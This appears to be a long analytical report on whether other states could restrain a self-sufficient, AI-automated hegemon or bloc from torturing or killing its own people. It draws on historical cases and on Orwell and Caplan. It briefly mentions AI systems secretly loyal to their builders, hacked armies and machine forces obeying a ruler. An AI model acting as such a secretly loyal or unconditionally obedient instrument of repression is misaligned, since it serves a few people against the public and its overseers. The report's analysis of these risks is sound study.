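# Whether other states could still restrain a self-sufficient AI-powered hegemon or bloc from cruelty at home

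## What an outside check is and what self-sufficiency would change

An external check on a state is anything outside it that makes its rulers treat their own people less cruelly than they otherwise would. Fear of invasion can be one, as can dependence on foreign customers who object to massacres. States have also faced domestic checks, because a government that brutalises its own soldiers, workers and taxpayers loses what those people provide. Artificial intelligence may remove much of this domestic restraint. If a government that relies on machines for its factories, army and police begins to torture a minority, it has no workers who could strike and no human soldiers who could refuse orders. The question is then who abroad could make it stop, and how.

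Whether other states could restrain a state from cruelty at home depends on how strong it is and on what it still lacks, so this report defines hegemony and self-sufficiency separately. Internal cruelty is a state's killing, torture, enslavement or severe persecution of those under its control. A hegemon is a state so much stronger than all others that no coalition of them could defeat or coerce it, a position close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A bloc is a group of states that trade, arm and plan together and could act as one power towards outsiders. A state or bloc is self-sufficient if it can keep up production, defence and policing without foreign suppliers or the willing work of its own people.

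That last definition has two halves, and a state could reach one without the other. A dictator with robot police and imported chips would no longer need subjects but would still need foreign suppliers. No state has reached either half. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the United States and China, the two producers of the most advanced AI, both rely on factories in Taiwan and on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the whole industry as a web of uneven dependence in which no country or company is self-sufficient.

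### Why rulers have needed the people they rule

Even a tyrant needs people to carry out his orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people might use AI to seize power, lists soldiers for armed force, civil servants for administration, and a workforce for economic output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds taxpayers and attributes much of what makes modern states bearable to these needs. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and concede political rights, and they had to be careful with their soldiers' families. Soldiers and policemen could refuse an order, and a population pushed too far might revolt.

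AI labour could undo each of these. The machines that do the work also generate the taxable income. Machine soldiers have no relatives in the crowd, and good enough surveillance finds a revolt before it forms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) made the military part of the argument early, warning that a small group could come to rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Forethought adds that once the machines obey one person, that person can discard even the allies who helped seize power, and atrocities could follow. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the fiscal argument. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, since such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less, but that reason would disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue.

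No automated state has existed yet, so writers on the subject turn to rentier states, which live on oil or mineral income and hardly need to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that a government funded by AI capital would need its citizens no more than one funded by oil. The paper overstates its case when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, since both governments have spent oil money freely on their citizens. Oil income has more reliably weakened the tie between rulers and citizens, by letting governments do without taxes and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Citizens lose political voice as a result, but this is a much less severe harm than torture.

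*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) gives firmer support because it studies massacre directly. It models when mass killing becomes likely and compares the results with data on countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts most killing where income from natural resources is large and labour productivity is low, and the data supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The logic carries over to AI uncomfortably well. A government that kills productive workers loses their output, but it loses little by killing people whose labour is worth little if its wealth comes from elsewhere. Still, every government in those data needed people to do the killing, so past evidence cannot test what would happen under full automation.

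*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes this picture and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It gives three reasons: borders will not keep out hostile AI agents, a machine that feels nothing cannot be loyal in any human sense, and regimes that justify themselves by economic growth remain exposed to the booms and slumps of the world economy. The point about slumps applies less to a self-sufficient state, which has largely left that economy. The point about loyalty matters only if machines that lack loyalty also fail to obey, which they might. Forethought worries about hacked armies and about systems secretly loyal to whoever built them. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines may end up depending on the people who write and guard the software, but they are a small group with little reason to speak up for a tortured minority.

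### Five channels of outside restraint

If the checks at home fail, foreigners can still restrain a ruler in five ways: invasion, rivalry that makes weakness dangerous, trade, refuge, and example or censure. Each depends on something the cruel state needs or fears. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, drew up a similar list for the kings of his day.

The threat of invasion restrains a state that fears losing a war. Invasion has also ended some of the worst killing, though less often than people tend to suppose. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) covers all 43 mass atrocities since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian deaths. According to the breakdown in the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, 16 ended because the killers had achieved their aims, 16 when the killers kept power but changed their methods, and 11 when foreign or domestic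 forces defeated the killers. None ended through a foreign armed intervention that stayed neutral. *When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) covers only killings by states and reports that about half stopped only when the perpetrators chose to stop, usually because they had finished. Neither survey can count the massacres that fear of invasion prevented, so both may understate how much the threat restrains states. They do show that rescue seldom comes once the killing is under way. Self-sufficiency alone does not remove the fear of invasion. A ruler would also need strong defences, which automated industry could supply.

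Rivalry between states can restrain cruelty even without sympathy from abroad. A king with dangerous neighbours could not risk wasting good soldiers and craftsmen, whatever the neighbours thought of his morals. This check works on a state that fears falling behind and draws its strength from its people. If the state no longer needs its people for strength, rivalry may lead it to treat them worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how competition between states, which once gave them reason to educate and enfranchise their people, now pushes them to hand defence and production to AI. After automation, a government that spends heavily on its people could fall behind its rivals.

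Trade restrains a state that needs foreign goods or buyers, and self-sufficiency removes that need by definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which automation spreads through mining, farming, manufacturing and defence, while cheap solar power cuts fuel imports. Countries come to depend on each other less, and diplomacy through trade loses its effect. The scenario is a story without measurements, and it leads to war rather than cruelty at home, but self-sufficiency weakens the restraint from trade in the same way in both cases.

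Refuge is the chance for a persecuted person to escape to a state that will not send them back. It restrains only a ruler who wants those people to stay, because they farm, pay taxes or know something useful. A government that runs on machines loses little when they go. It might let them leave, in which case refuge saves the victims without restraining the government. If it wants to keep them, machines can guard the border cheaply. Even when people are free to leave, another country has to let them in.

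Foreign example and censure work by embarrassing a ruler. A freer country next door shows subjects what they are missing, and condemnation from abroad can unsettle the ruler's officials and allies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that a single totalitarian world government would leave no freer state for comparison. In a self-sufficient state, the comparison could lose its effect much sooner, because it is harmless to a ruler whose subjects cannot strike and whose police cannot mutiny. Some rulers would still want the good opinion of foreigners for its own sake, and that may restrain them more than one would expect.

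### When outside pressure is enough

A simple condition ties the channels together. Outsiders restrain a ruler when

p × L > G

where G is what the ruler gains from cruelty, L is the loss that outsiders can inflict, and p is the chance that they see the cruelty, can act and choose to act. Take an 80% chance that outsiders learn of the torture, a 50% chance that they then have some means of acting, and a 25% chance that they use it. Multiplied together, these make p equal to 0.1. If G is 5 and L is 100, the ruler expects to lose 10 for the sake of 5 and holds back. Now let self-sufficiency cut L to 20. The expected loss falls to 2 and the torture goes ahead. Before, a 5% chance of action was the break-even point; now it is 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a state can escape restraint although nobody abroad has become any more callous.

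L must include only the loss that the ruler can avoid by stopping the cruelty. An embargo that a rival would impose anyway gives the ruler no reason to spare anyone. The term p fits the deliberate channels, especially invasion and sanctions, better than it fits rivalry, where the ruler suffers the loss without anyone deciding to punish cruelty.

G can also change, though whether it would rise or fall is disputed. If G is counted net of the ruler's losses at home, automation raises it, because torture no longer reduces production or risks a mutiny. If G rises to 12, even the old L of 100 is too small to restrain the ruler. But autocrats repress partly to stay in power, and 80,000 Hours grants that a ruler who was certain of staying would have less rational cause to torture dissidents. If G falls to 1, an expected loss of 2 is enough to restrain a self-sufficient state. 80,000 Hours is not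 reassured by this, since spite and fanaticism would remain, and it is probably right.

Political scientists have studied similar conditions. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, used a game-theoretic model to examine whether limited intervention could have reduced the death toll in Syria. One approach was to penalize the killing of civilians and reduce what the killers gained from it. The alternative was to prop up a balance of power between the two sides until they negotiated, which in the model led the government to commit more atrocities. Some of the 16 cases in which killers changed their methods also fit, since they sometimes changed because of growing military, political or economic harm to themselves. The share of such endings has grown in recent decades. L can therefore matter even when nobody wins a war.

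But it leaves out a good deal, including how pressure changes the behaviour of people other than the ruler. Critics of intervention say that the promise of foreign help encourages weak minorities to rebel and so brings on the killing it was meant to prevent. Kydd and Straus (2013) set out to model this argument in *The Road to Hell?*. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, note that massacres sometimes follow external pressure on the group in power. Both worries come from civil wars. Under automated policing a minority could hardly rebel at all, so the encouragement to revolt would matter less, but a frightened ruler might still respond with violence.

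A more serious omission is the ruler who values cruelty for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that fanatical belief contributed heavily to eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The condition can cover such a ruler if G is enormous, but then no realistic L is large enough. David Althaus, who writes on malevolence and fanaticism, adds that bargains fail here too. A selfish ruler will give up some cruelty in exchange for something else, but one who wants the suffering has much less to trade.

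### Three arrangements of power

Whether outsiders keep any influence over a cruel state depends on who the outsiders are. There might be one hegemon, several self-sufficient rivals with none strong enough to dominate the rest, or blocs that still buy from each other what they cannot make at home.

One school predicts that a hegemon would face no outside check. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* observes that a global totalitarian government would face no pressure from other states, which is one of the main ways such regimes have fallen. In the terms of the condition, L is close to zero and p hardly matters. On this view, the hegemon need not be cruel, but its conduct at home will depend on what its rulers want. Critics can point to the soft channels of refuge and censure, which need no army, and to the possibility that the hegemon might protect people in every country but its own.

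The sharpest disagreement is over whether self-sufficient rivals would restrain one another. Believers in the balance of power expect several strong states to do so. 80,000 Hours supplies part of the argument, saying that most countries have strong reasons to resist the rise of a lasting totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for them. Althaus doubts that this would be enough. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and a cruel regime's survival may depend on how easy defence is compared with attack and on how other countries weigh suffering against sovereignty and their own costs. The two are partly answering different questions, since a state with good reason to stop a neighbour from conquering it may still have no reason to care what happens in that neighbour's prisons. According to Althaus, the article puts the chance of a totalitarian regime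 controlling the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus agrees that control of everything is very unlikely, but thinks it may be more than 1% likely that a totalitarian or fanatical regime holds a substantial share of the future and causes vast suffering there without end.

Sceptics of the balance therefore expect rivals to leave each other free to be cruel. Mutual deterrence, in which each side refrains from attack because the other could answer with unacceptable harm, would make L very large but p tiny. If L is 100 and p is 0.01, the expected loss is only 1, which would not deter a ruler with a G of 5. 80,000 Hours describes a worse scenario, in which AI makes permanently binding commitments possible and a state uses threats to force others to recognise its regime for ever.

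Of the three arrangements, blocs that still trade offer the most hope to people who believe in outside checks, because each bloc can withhold something the other needs. Believers predict that cruelty will have consequences there, but that these will weaken as each bloc learns to make its own supplies. Sceptics predict that governments will save their leverage for their own security and markets, and will use little of it to protect people abroad. They would add that a cruel state's partners within its bloc have strong reasons to ignore the cruelty.

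## The Roman Empire and the divided Europe after it

Edward Gibbon believed that the Europeans of his day were safer from tyrants than the Romans had been, because Europe had many governments and Rome had only one. In *Of the constitution of the Roman Empire*, the third chapter of his *Decline and Fall*, Gibbon (1776) argued that the subjects of emperors such as Nero and Domitian suffered more than other victims of despotism for two reasons. They still remembered their old freedom, so they felt its loss more keenly, and they could not escape the emperor's reach.

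Gibbon argues that even a modern king who has no conscience and whose people do not resist him would soon feel a "gentle restraint" from abroad. It would come from the example of other kings, the dread of censure in his own lifetime, the advice of his allies and the fear of his enemies. A man who had angered the king could slip across a nearby border, find safety, start a new career, complain freely and perhaps take his revenge. A Roman who had angered the emperor could do none of this, because beyond the frontier he would find only ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not know, and dependent kings who would gladly hand him back to win the emperor's protection.

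This argument combines two claims, that neighbours may make a ruler less cruel and that they may save some of his victims. The second can be true even if the first is false. Gibbon's starting point, a king who meets no resistance at home, is also relevant to self-sufficient states. Such a king is much like a ruler with automated police, except that he still needed soldiers and taxpayers to face his enemies.

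Rome gives the first claim only weak support. Gibbon thought humanity had never been happier than between Domitian's death in AD 96 and Commodus's accession in 180, when Rome had no equal and good emperors ruled it. He added that this happiness depended on the character of one man. The lack of outside checks allowed good government as well as bad. People close to bad emperors removed them. Members of their households killed Caligula and Domitian, and Nero lost his throne after his guards abandoned him. Gibbon says the conspirators acted to save themselves, with no thought of restoring liberty.

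Rome never controlled the larger German tribes or the highly advanced Parthian Empire to its east (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, *The Balance of Power in World History*, 2007). Parthia could fight Roman armies, but nothing in Gibbon's chapter suggests that fear of Parthia made any emperor kinder to the senators he suspected.

### The Huguenots and those who could not leave

The flight of the Huguenots, the Protestants of France, is a good test of Gibbon's claim about refuge. In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given them religious freedom since 1598. He shut their churches and schools, tried to force them to become Catholics, and punished attempts to leave with life imprisonment, deportation into slavery or death. About 200,000 fled anyway, most of them to neighbouring Protestant countries. Within three weeks of the revocation, Frederick William, the ruler of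 Brandenburg-Prussia, offered them a home. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came to his country of about 1.5 million people, and he gave them abandoned houses, loans and a long exemption from most taxes.

Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, measured Prussia's gain from the Huguenot refugees. He matched a list of the refugees in each town in 1700 with a register of Prussia's 750 textile manufactories in 1802, and compared how much the manufactories produced with the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials. Each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population was associated with about 1.5% higher productivity a century later. Huguenots averaged 5.8% of the population in the host towns in his sample, which implies a productivity gain of nearly 9%.

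Officials might have sent the refugees to towns that were going to prosper anyway, so Hornung used the population losses of the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648. Plague had emptied some towns far more than others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with their economies, and the government steered Huguenots towards the emptier ones. The gains remained substantial when he used only the differences in settlement that these losses explained, but they took a long time to appear. Many of the first subsidised manufactories failed because Prussians could not afford luxury goods, and the lasting benefit probably came from the local apprentices whom the refugees trained.

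Gibbon was right that a divided Europe could offer victims a refuge and a new livelihood, but the refuge was only as safe as the state that gave it. A large group of Huguenots had settled in Mannheim, in south-western Germany. When French troops captured the town in 1689, the whole colony had to flee again, to Prussia.

Frederick William's motives are more worrying. He sympathised with the Huguenots as fellow Calvinists, but he also wanted taxpayers, recruits and skilled craftsmen for a country depopulated by war and plague. In February 1686, only months after inviting the Huguenots, he began to turn away those who were unskilled. Almost no refugee would have skills needed by a government that runs on machines. Such a government might still admit refugees out of religious or moral sympathy, but no longer out of economic interest.

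The Huguenots are evidence against Gibbon's view that a divided Europe restrained persecutors. Louis wanted to keep them, and he lost many of the most skilled to his rivals. If the threat of losing subjects ever restrains a king, it should have restrained him. According to Hornung, Louis had assumed that only debtors and people without property or special skills would leave, so he badly underestimated L, the loss that his cruelty would bring. That explains the decision of 1685, but not why the policy continued after the losses became clear. For the next century, French kings apparently cared more about religious unity than about keeping skilled workers, and French Protestants regained legal recognition only in 1787, under Louis XVI.

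Other persecutions also flourished among rival states. European courts put to death roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, most of them in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Perhaps half died in the Holy Roman Empire, which was divided into many German territories, so the next jurisdiction was often a day's walk away. *Witch Trials* (2018), by the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, argues that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing their zeal against witches. If it is right, rivalry made the killing worse. Kings can copy persecution from their equals as well as the restraint Gibbon expected them to learn.

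Colonial slavery is the largest exception. Ships from Portugal, Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and other states carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa. These states fought one another repeatedly, and their rivalry made them want more sugar revenue and more islands. The rivalry occasionally helped fugitives. Spain continued to hold slaves, but from 1693 it offered freedom to people who escaped from English Carolina to Florida and became Catholics. This weakened a rival colony and required little of Spain.

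In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe grew rich and inventive because no empire reunited it after Rome fell. Competing rulers had to bargain with merchants, towns and taxpayers, and a thinker banned by one government could often work under another. Scheidel also counts the harms of division, including centuries of war and the conquest and enslavement of people overseas. The benefits he describes depend heavily on rulers needing money and talent from people who can withhold them or take them elsewhere. Self-sufficient states would largely have lost that need.

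### Qin's conquest and its collapse

Even these limited benefits last only as long as the division does. China was once as divided as Europe, and it ended up under a single ruler. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries the Chinese states behaved largely in line with balance-of-power theory. Several tried to dominate the rest, and each time their neighbours or the burdens of conquest brought them down. Then Qin, a weaker state on the western edge, began reforms in 356 BC, and by 221 BC it had conquered all the others.

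Qin's reforms gave its rulers more control over their population than any rival had. Officials rose by merit, and the administration reached down to individual households. The government gave land to every registered man to encourage farming, but it also conscripted the men and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. Soldiers earned land, honours and servants for victory, and could face torture or death if they deserted, surrendered or lost. Fear of enemies, one of Gibbon's four restraints, gave Qin as good a reason to terrorise its peasants as to give them land.

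The other states should have united against Qin but mostly did not. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those. Hui counts only eight times that its rivals responded as allies. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. Its six main targets also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Each wanted quick gains over its neighbours, and until 284 BC the large eastern state of Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin.

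When its enemies did cooperate, Qin worked to divide them. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. The king did so, but Qin gave him only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Qin also killed enemy soldiers in large numbers so that beaten states could not recover. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Nothing in Hui's account suggests that any coalition formed for the sake of Qin's own subjects, even when coalitions could still have won.

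After the last rival state fell, the First Emperor kept expanding on several frontiers at once. His subjects owed military service, forced labour, a land tax and a head tax. According to Hui, obedience came to mean hard labour, starvation or even death, so people had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread across the empire after the emperor died, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after its final conquest.

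Conscripts began the revolt against Qin. According to the traditional account, heavy rain in 209 BC delayed some 900 men on their way to garrison duty. Two of them, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, reasoned that since the penalty for arriving late was death, they might as well die as rebels. The death penalty may be an embellishment, because legal texts from the tomb of a Qin official prescribe only reprimands and fines for late arrival at labour service. Either way, Qin was vulnerable because it had to assemble, march and arm the people it oppressed.

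The restraint on Qin was entirely internal, and automated forces could remove that kind of restraint. A ruler with machine soldiers would never need to gather 900 desperate men in one place. However, much of Qin's harshness came from its need for labourers and soldiers, so a state with machines would have less reason to work peasants to death on a wall. That would help peasants in general, but it would not protect a minority whom the ruler hates or fears.

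The revolt restored the old states only briefly. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire within a few years, and Hui notes that the bureaucracy and army the First Emperor had created made this much easier. A hegemon's subjects may overthrow their ruler and still leave the institutions he used to dominate them to whoever comes next.

### How often balances last

The best-known theory of the balance of power predicts that cases like Qin will be very rare. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist most closely associated with it, held that when one state threatens to dominate, others arm themselves or form alliances until they have restored the balance. Because the theory grew out of European history, Kaufman and colleagues tested it on eight cases from outside modern Europe: the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, the constitution of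 the Roman Republic, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Hegemony emerged repeatedly in these cases.

Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) summarises a much larger survey that the editors also drew on. The survey covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was the exception because it never had a single dominant power. On this evidence, someone who knew only that a world contained several competing states should give roughly even odds that one would come to dominate.

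Hegemons that no coalition could defeat must have been less common than those odds imply, because Kaufman and colleagues use a looser standard. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they treat a system as hierarchical once a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. This includes milder relationships, such as Ming China's overlordship of Korea and Vietnam. The survey also records only who dominated whom, so it does not show how rulers treated people at home.

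Dominance has usually ended as well. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *U.S. Hegemony*, find that in most complex systems one state rose above the others, stayed at its peak for a while and then declined. China broke up again after 221 BC, although Oxford University Press presents it as the great exception, an empire that never did. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, takes two of its cases from China, in the third and sixth centuries AD. It also observes that when one of three powers suddenly weakens, the other two have a strong incentive to race each other for the spoils, which is close to the opposite of balancing.

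Scholars still dispute how much of the theory survives. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and concluded that they count strongly against treating balance as the normal condition of international politics, although a weak version of the theory might be salvageable. Kaufman and colleagues write that balancing fails because each state would rather leave the common defence to others, because it is often unclear who the real threat is, and because some governments prefer to join the winner for a share of the gains. They also note that Europe benefited from the arrival of strong newcomers from its margins, above all Russia and the United States. A system that already covers the globe has no outside states that could join it in this way.

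Hui argues that Europe stayed divided when China did not because Europe's strongest rulers, the kings of France and the Habsburgs of Austria and Spain, were too badly organised to conquer the continent. Hui calls this a balance of relative weaknesses. These rulers hired expensive mercenaries instead of raising national armies, and they raised cash by borrowing against future taxes and selling public offices. Unpaid troops mutinied, creditors took over the revenue, and wars tended to change little.

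European rulers were also less ruthless towards each other than Qin had been. They seldom broke diplomatic norms without an excuse, and they did not slaughter defeated armies. Hui accepts that shared norms may explain this, but adds that a king who depended on allies could hardly massacre soldiers he might need the next year. Europeans did use brutal methods against the peoples they colonised, so any restraint they learned from living among equals did not extend beyond Europe.

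Stronger states appeared later, and they behaved more like Qin. Prussia, which had taken in Huguenot refugees, reformed its administration, grew strong enough to beat Austria in 1740, and later joined Austria and Russia in dividing up Poland. Revolutionary France went further, with universal conscription, direct rule and national taxation, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. In Hui's view, he failed partly because France's sudden transformation alarmed everyone at once, whereas Qin had risen slowly and for decades seemed just one threat among several. The states he conquered also lacked bureaucracies he could govern through. Some historians think the resistance to Napoleon was half-hearted, but Hui replies that Britain's determination alone made it much stronger than any resistance Qin had faced.

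Her explanation rests on a comparison of two systems some two thousand years apart, so it deserves caution. If it is right, Europe's long balance is a poor guide to a world of automated states, because it depended on governments that could not raise enough men and money from their own territory. AI would remove that weakness. A government whose machines assessed the taxes, ran the provinces and fought the wars would not need mercenaries or venal officials, and it could administer a conquered country almost as easily as its own. Its rivals might have the same machines, and defence might become so strong that no state could conquer another, as with the three superstates that George Orwell imagined. The division would then last, but the people inside each state would still depend on a neighbour's willingness to take them in.

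## Orwell's three unconquerable states and Caplan's world government

George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) predicted that two or three great states would divide the earth, each sealed off under its own oligarchy and none able to conquer another. If this division were permanent, people might have no better country to flee to. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), by contrast, argued that the sight of freer countries gradually weakens totalitarian governments, so the great danger is a single world government. Neither man was writing about automated states, but both arguments change once a ruler no longer needs people.

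### How safety from defeat frees a ruler

Orwell argued that ordinary people and small nations can fight for themselves when the best weapon is cheap, as muskets and rifles were, but that power gathers in the few states able to build it when it is expensive, as tanks and bombers are. The atomic bomb seemed to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell thought these countries would probably agree tacitly not to use it on each other and would keep it for threatening people who could not retaliate. This would end large wars but also take away whatever hope of revolt oppressed peoples had.

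In a private letter of May 1944, which the Daily Beast reprinted as *George Orwell’s Letter On Why He Wrote ‘1984’* (2013), Orwell had already explained why this would corrupt the rulers. He wrote that Hitler could say the Jews had started the war, and if he survived, that would become official history. Hitler could not say that two and two make five, because his gunners needed them to make four. But in a world of two or three great states that could not conquer each other, he could say that two and two make five as well.

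In Orwell's novel *1984* (1949), the hero reads a forbidden book, supposedly by a dissident, that gives the argument in full. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia each have nearly everything they need within their own borders, and any one of them could hold out against the other two. Rulers have always lied to their subjects, but in the past a government that also deceived itself about guns or harvests sooner or later lost a war. Fear of losing therefore kept every ruling class somewhat honest and competent. The rulers of the three states have no such fear, so they can do what they like at home.

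Orwell's three states are still at war with each other, but only over distant territory and with no risk of serious defeat. Orwell adds that a permanent peace would have much the same effect, because each state would still be free from outside danger. The rulers face only two remaining limits: they must keep their followers from starving in numbers large enough to cause trouble, and they must keep their armies level with those of their rivals, which are equally backward. A ruler whose workers were machines would escape the first limit.

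The argument shows more convincingly that rulers who fear defeat must face facts than that they must spare people. A government can keep accurate records of its torture chambers, just as it can of its steel output. The conclusion about sparing people also requires the premise that cruelty wastes people whom the state needs in order to win.

### What cruelty has cost in war

Stalin's purge of the Red Army is the standard example. In 1937 and 1938 he removed some 35,000 officers, and his police shot many of them, including most of the senior commanders. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, the Finns, who numbered under four million, held out for more than three months. About 127,000 Soviet soldiers and roughly 26,000 Finns died before Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory. Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the purge, because the army had also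 grown too fast and planned badly for winter. But Stalin responded much as Orwell's theory predicts, by replacing his defence commissar and letting thousands of purged officers return to the army, some of them straight from prison.

Stalin showed mercy only when it served his needs. That same spring, his police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers, at Katyn and other sites. They had sent the rocket designer Sergei Korolev to a gold mine in the Kolyma camps, where many prisoners died, but in 1940 they moved him to a prison design office because the state wanted aircraft. Military competition probably saved his life, but he remained a prisoner until 1944.

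From April 1933 the Nazi government wasted scientific talent by dismissing Jewish and politically suspect academics, and German universities lost about 18% of their mathematics professors within two years. The economist Fabian Waldinger, in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared the damage from these dismissals with that from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments normally differ), and the loss lasted for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. In earlier work on mathematicians, Waldinger found that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors cut a doctoral student's chance of becoming a full professor by ten percentage points.

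Germany's enemies gained some of what it lost. Hans Bethe, a physicist whom the University of Tübingen dismissed in 1933, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb.

Cruelty also made enemies of people who might have given in. In his 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, Orwell suggested that some small European countries might have accepted German rule if the Germans had kept some of their promises. Instead, the Germans aroused such hatred that getting rid of them soon became a sufficient war aim. Orwell also wrote that hundreds of thousands of Russians went over to the Germans, and comparable numbers of Germans and Italians had gone over to the other side before the war, but only a few score Britons and Americans changed sides. He warned, however, that evidence about morale can prove almost anything.

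In these cases, competition punished cruelty but did not restrain it. Hitler never recalled the physicists, and Louis XIV never recalled the Huguenots. The penalty may also be too small to decide a war. The Soviet Union had one of the most murderous governments in history and still beat Germany, and Caplan notes that Stalin built nuclear weapons with amazing speed once he made them his top priority.

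Competition between states has not protected people whom their own government considered useless. Between January 1940 and August 1941, German doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients. Administrators calculated how much food and money the murders had saved, and believed they helped the war effort. Protests at home, especially by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, helped end the gassings, but doctors kept killing patients with starvation and drugs. Full automation would make nearly everyone as useless to the state as those officials thought the patients were.

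If machines do the fighting and the research, cruelty loses most of its disadvantages for a ruler. A machine army has no deserters, and an automated laboratory does not lose its best physicist when the government persecutes a minority. Some disadvantages would remain. During a long transition, a ruler would still need engineers and might treat them well. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news, which helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A ruler whose machines are trained to report only what pleases him could make the same mistake. But he could correct it by having them report accurately, without treating his prisoners any better.

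Machines would also make it easier to lie to the public without weakening the army. In Orwell's novel, the Party tolerates scientific method in weapons research and police spying and suppresses it everywhere else. This is hard with human scientists, who have to reason honestly in their research and still believe the Party's lies. Software could calculate a shell's path correctly while the state teaches citizens that two and two make five.

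Orwell therefore overestimated how much fear of defeat restrains rulers, at least in an automated world. A ruler who could still be conquered might be terrified of his neighbours, keep accurate records and run efficient factories, and still torture a minority because doing so takes away nothing he needs for the war.

### Caplan's case for having neighbours

Caplan's argument depends much more on what rulers and their officials believe than on how well they fight. He starts with how the three largest totalitarian governments ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which had faced no serious opposition at home. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives. Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes. Both governments were very secure while they starved millions of people, and reform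 began when conditions were comparatively good.

In his view, the new leaders softened mainly because freer countries existed, and officials who could travel saw that people there were richer and happier. A government can shut out such knowledge, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas. It grows slowly and falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers must therefore choose between exposing their future leaders to corrupting influences and becoming weak.

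This explains the later reforms better than the earlier ones. Deng Xiaoping visited Singapore and Japan in 1978, just as he began to open up China's economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev toured Western Europe several times before he led the Soviet Union. But Stalin's heirs had mostly seen little of the West when they released more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953. They had all lived in fear of arrest under Stalin, which seems a likelier motive than envy of foreign prosperity. The first softening of Soviet rule after Stalin may therefore have owed little to any outside check.

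Automation could remove Caplan's dilemma without a world government. A closed state falls behind because its people cannot learn from foreigners. If machines do its research, it may keep up with its borders closed, and software can process foreign journals without making citizens want to live abroad. Caplan thought that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for dictators might solve the problem of succession. An army of machines that kept obeying a dead ruler's instructions would be another solution. Caplan also acknowledged that a government might need less violence if its subjects were drugged or genetically docile, so the most durable tyranny is not necessarily the most violent.

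Caplan, who admits his figures are guesses, gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government a chance of about 20% at most, since a quarter of 20% is already 5%. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower because it expects few long-lasting tyrannies to be truly perpetual. That only partly answers Caplan, whose estimate only requires the government to last a thousand years, not forever.

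### One government for the whole world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) begins its history of the idea with Dante, who wanted one emperor over everyone because a man who possessed everything would covet nothing. That might stop a ruler from wanting more land, but it would not protect a minority he hated.

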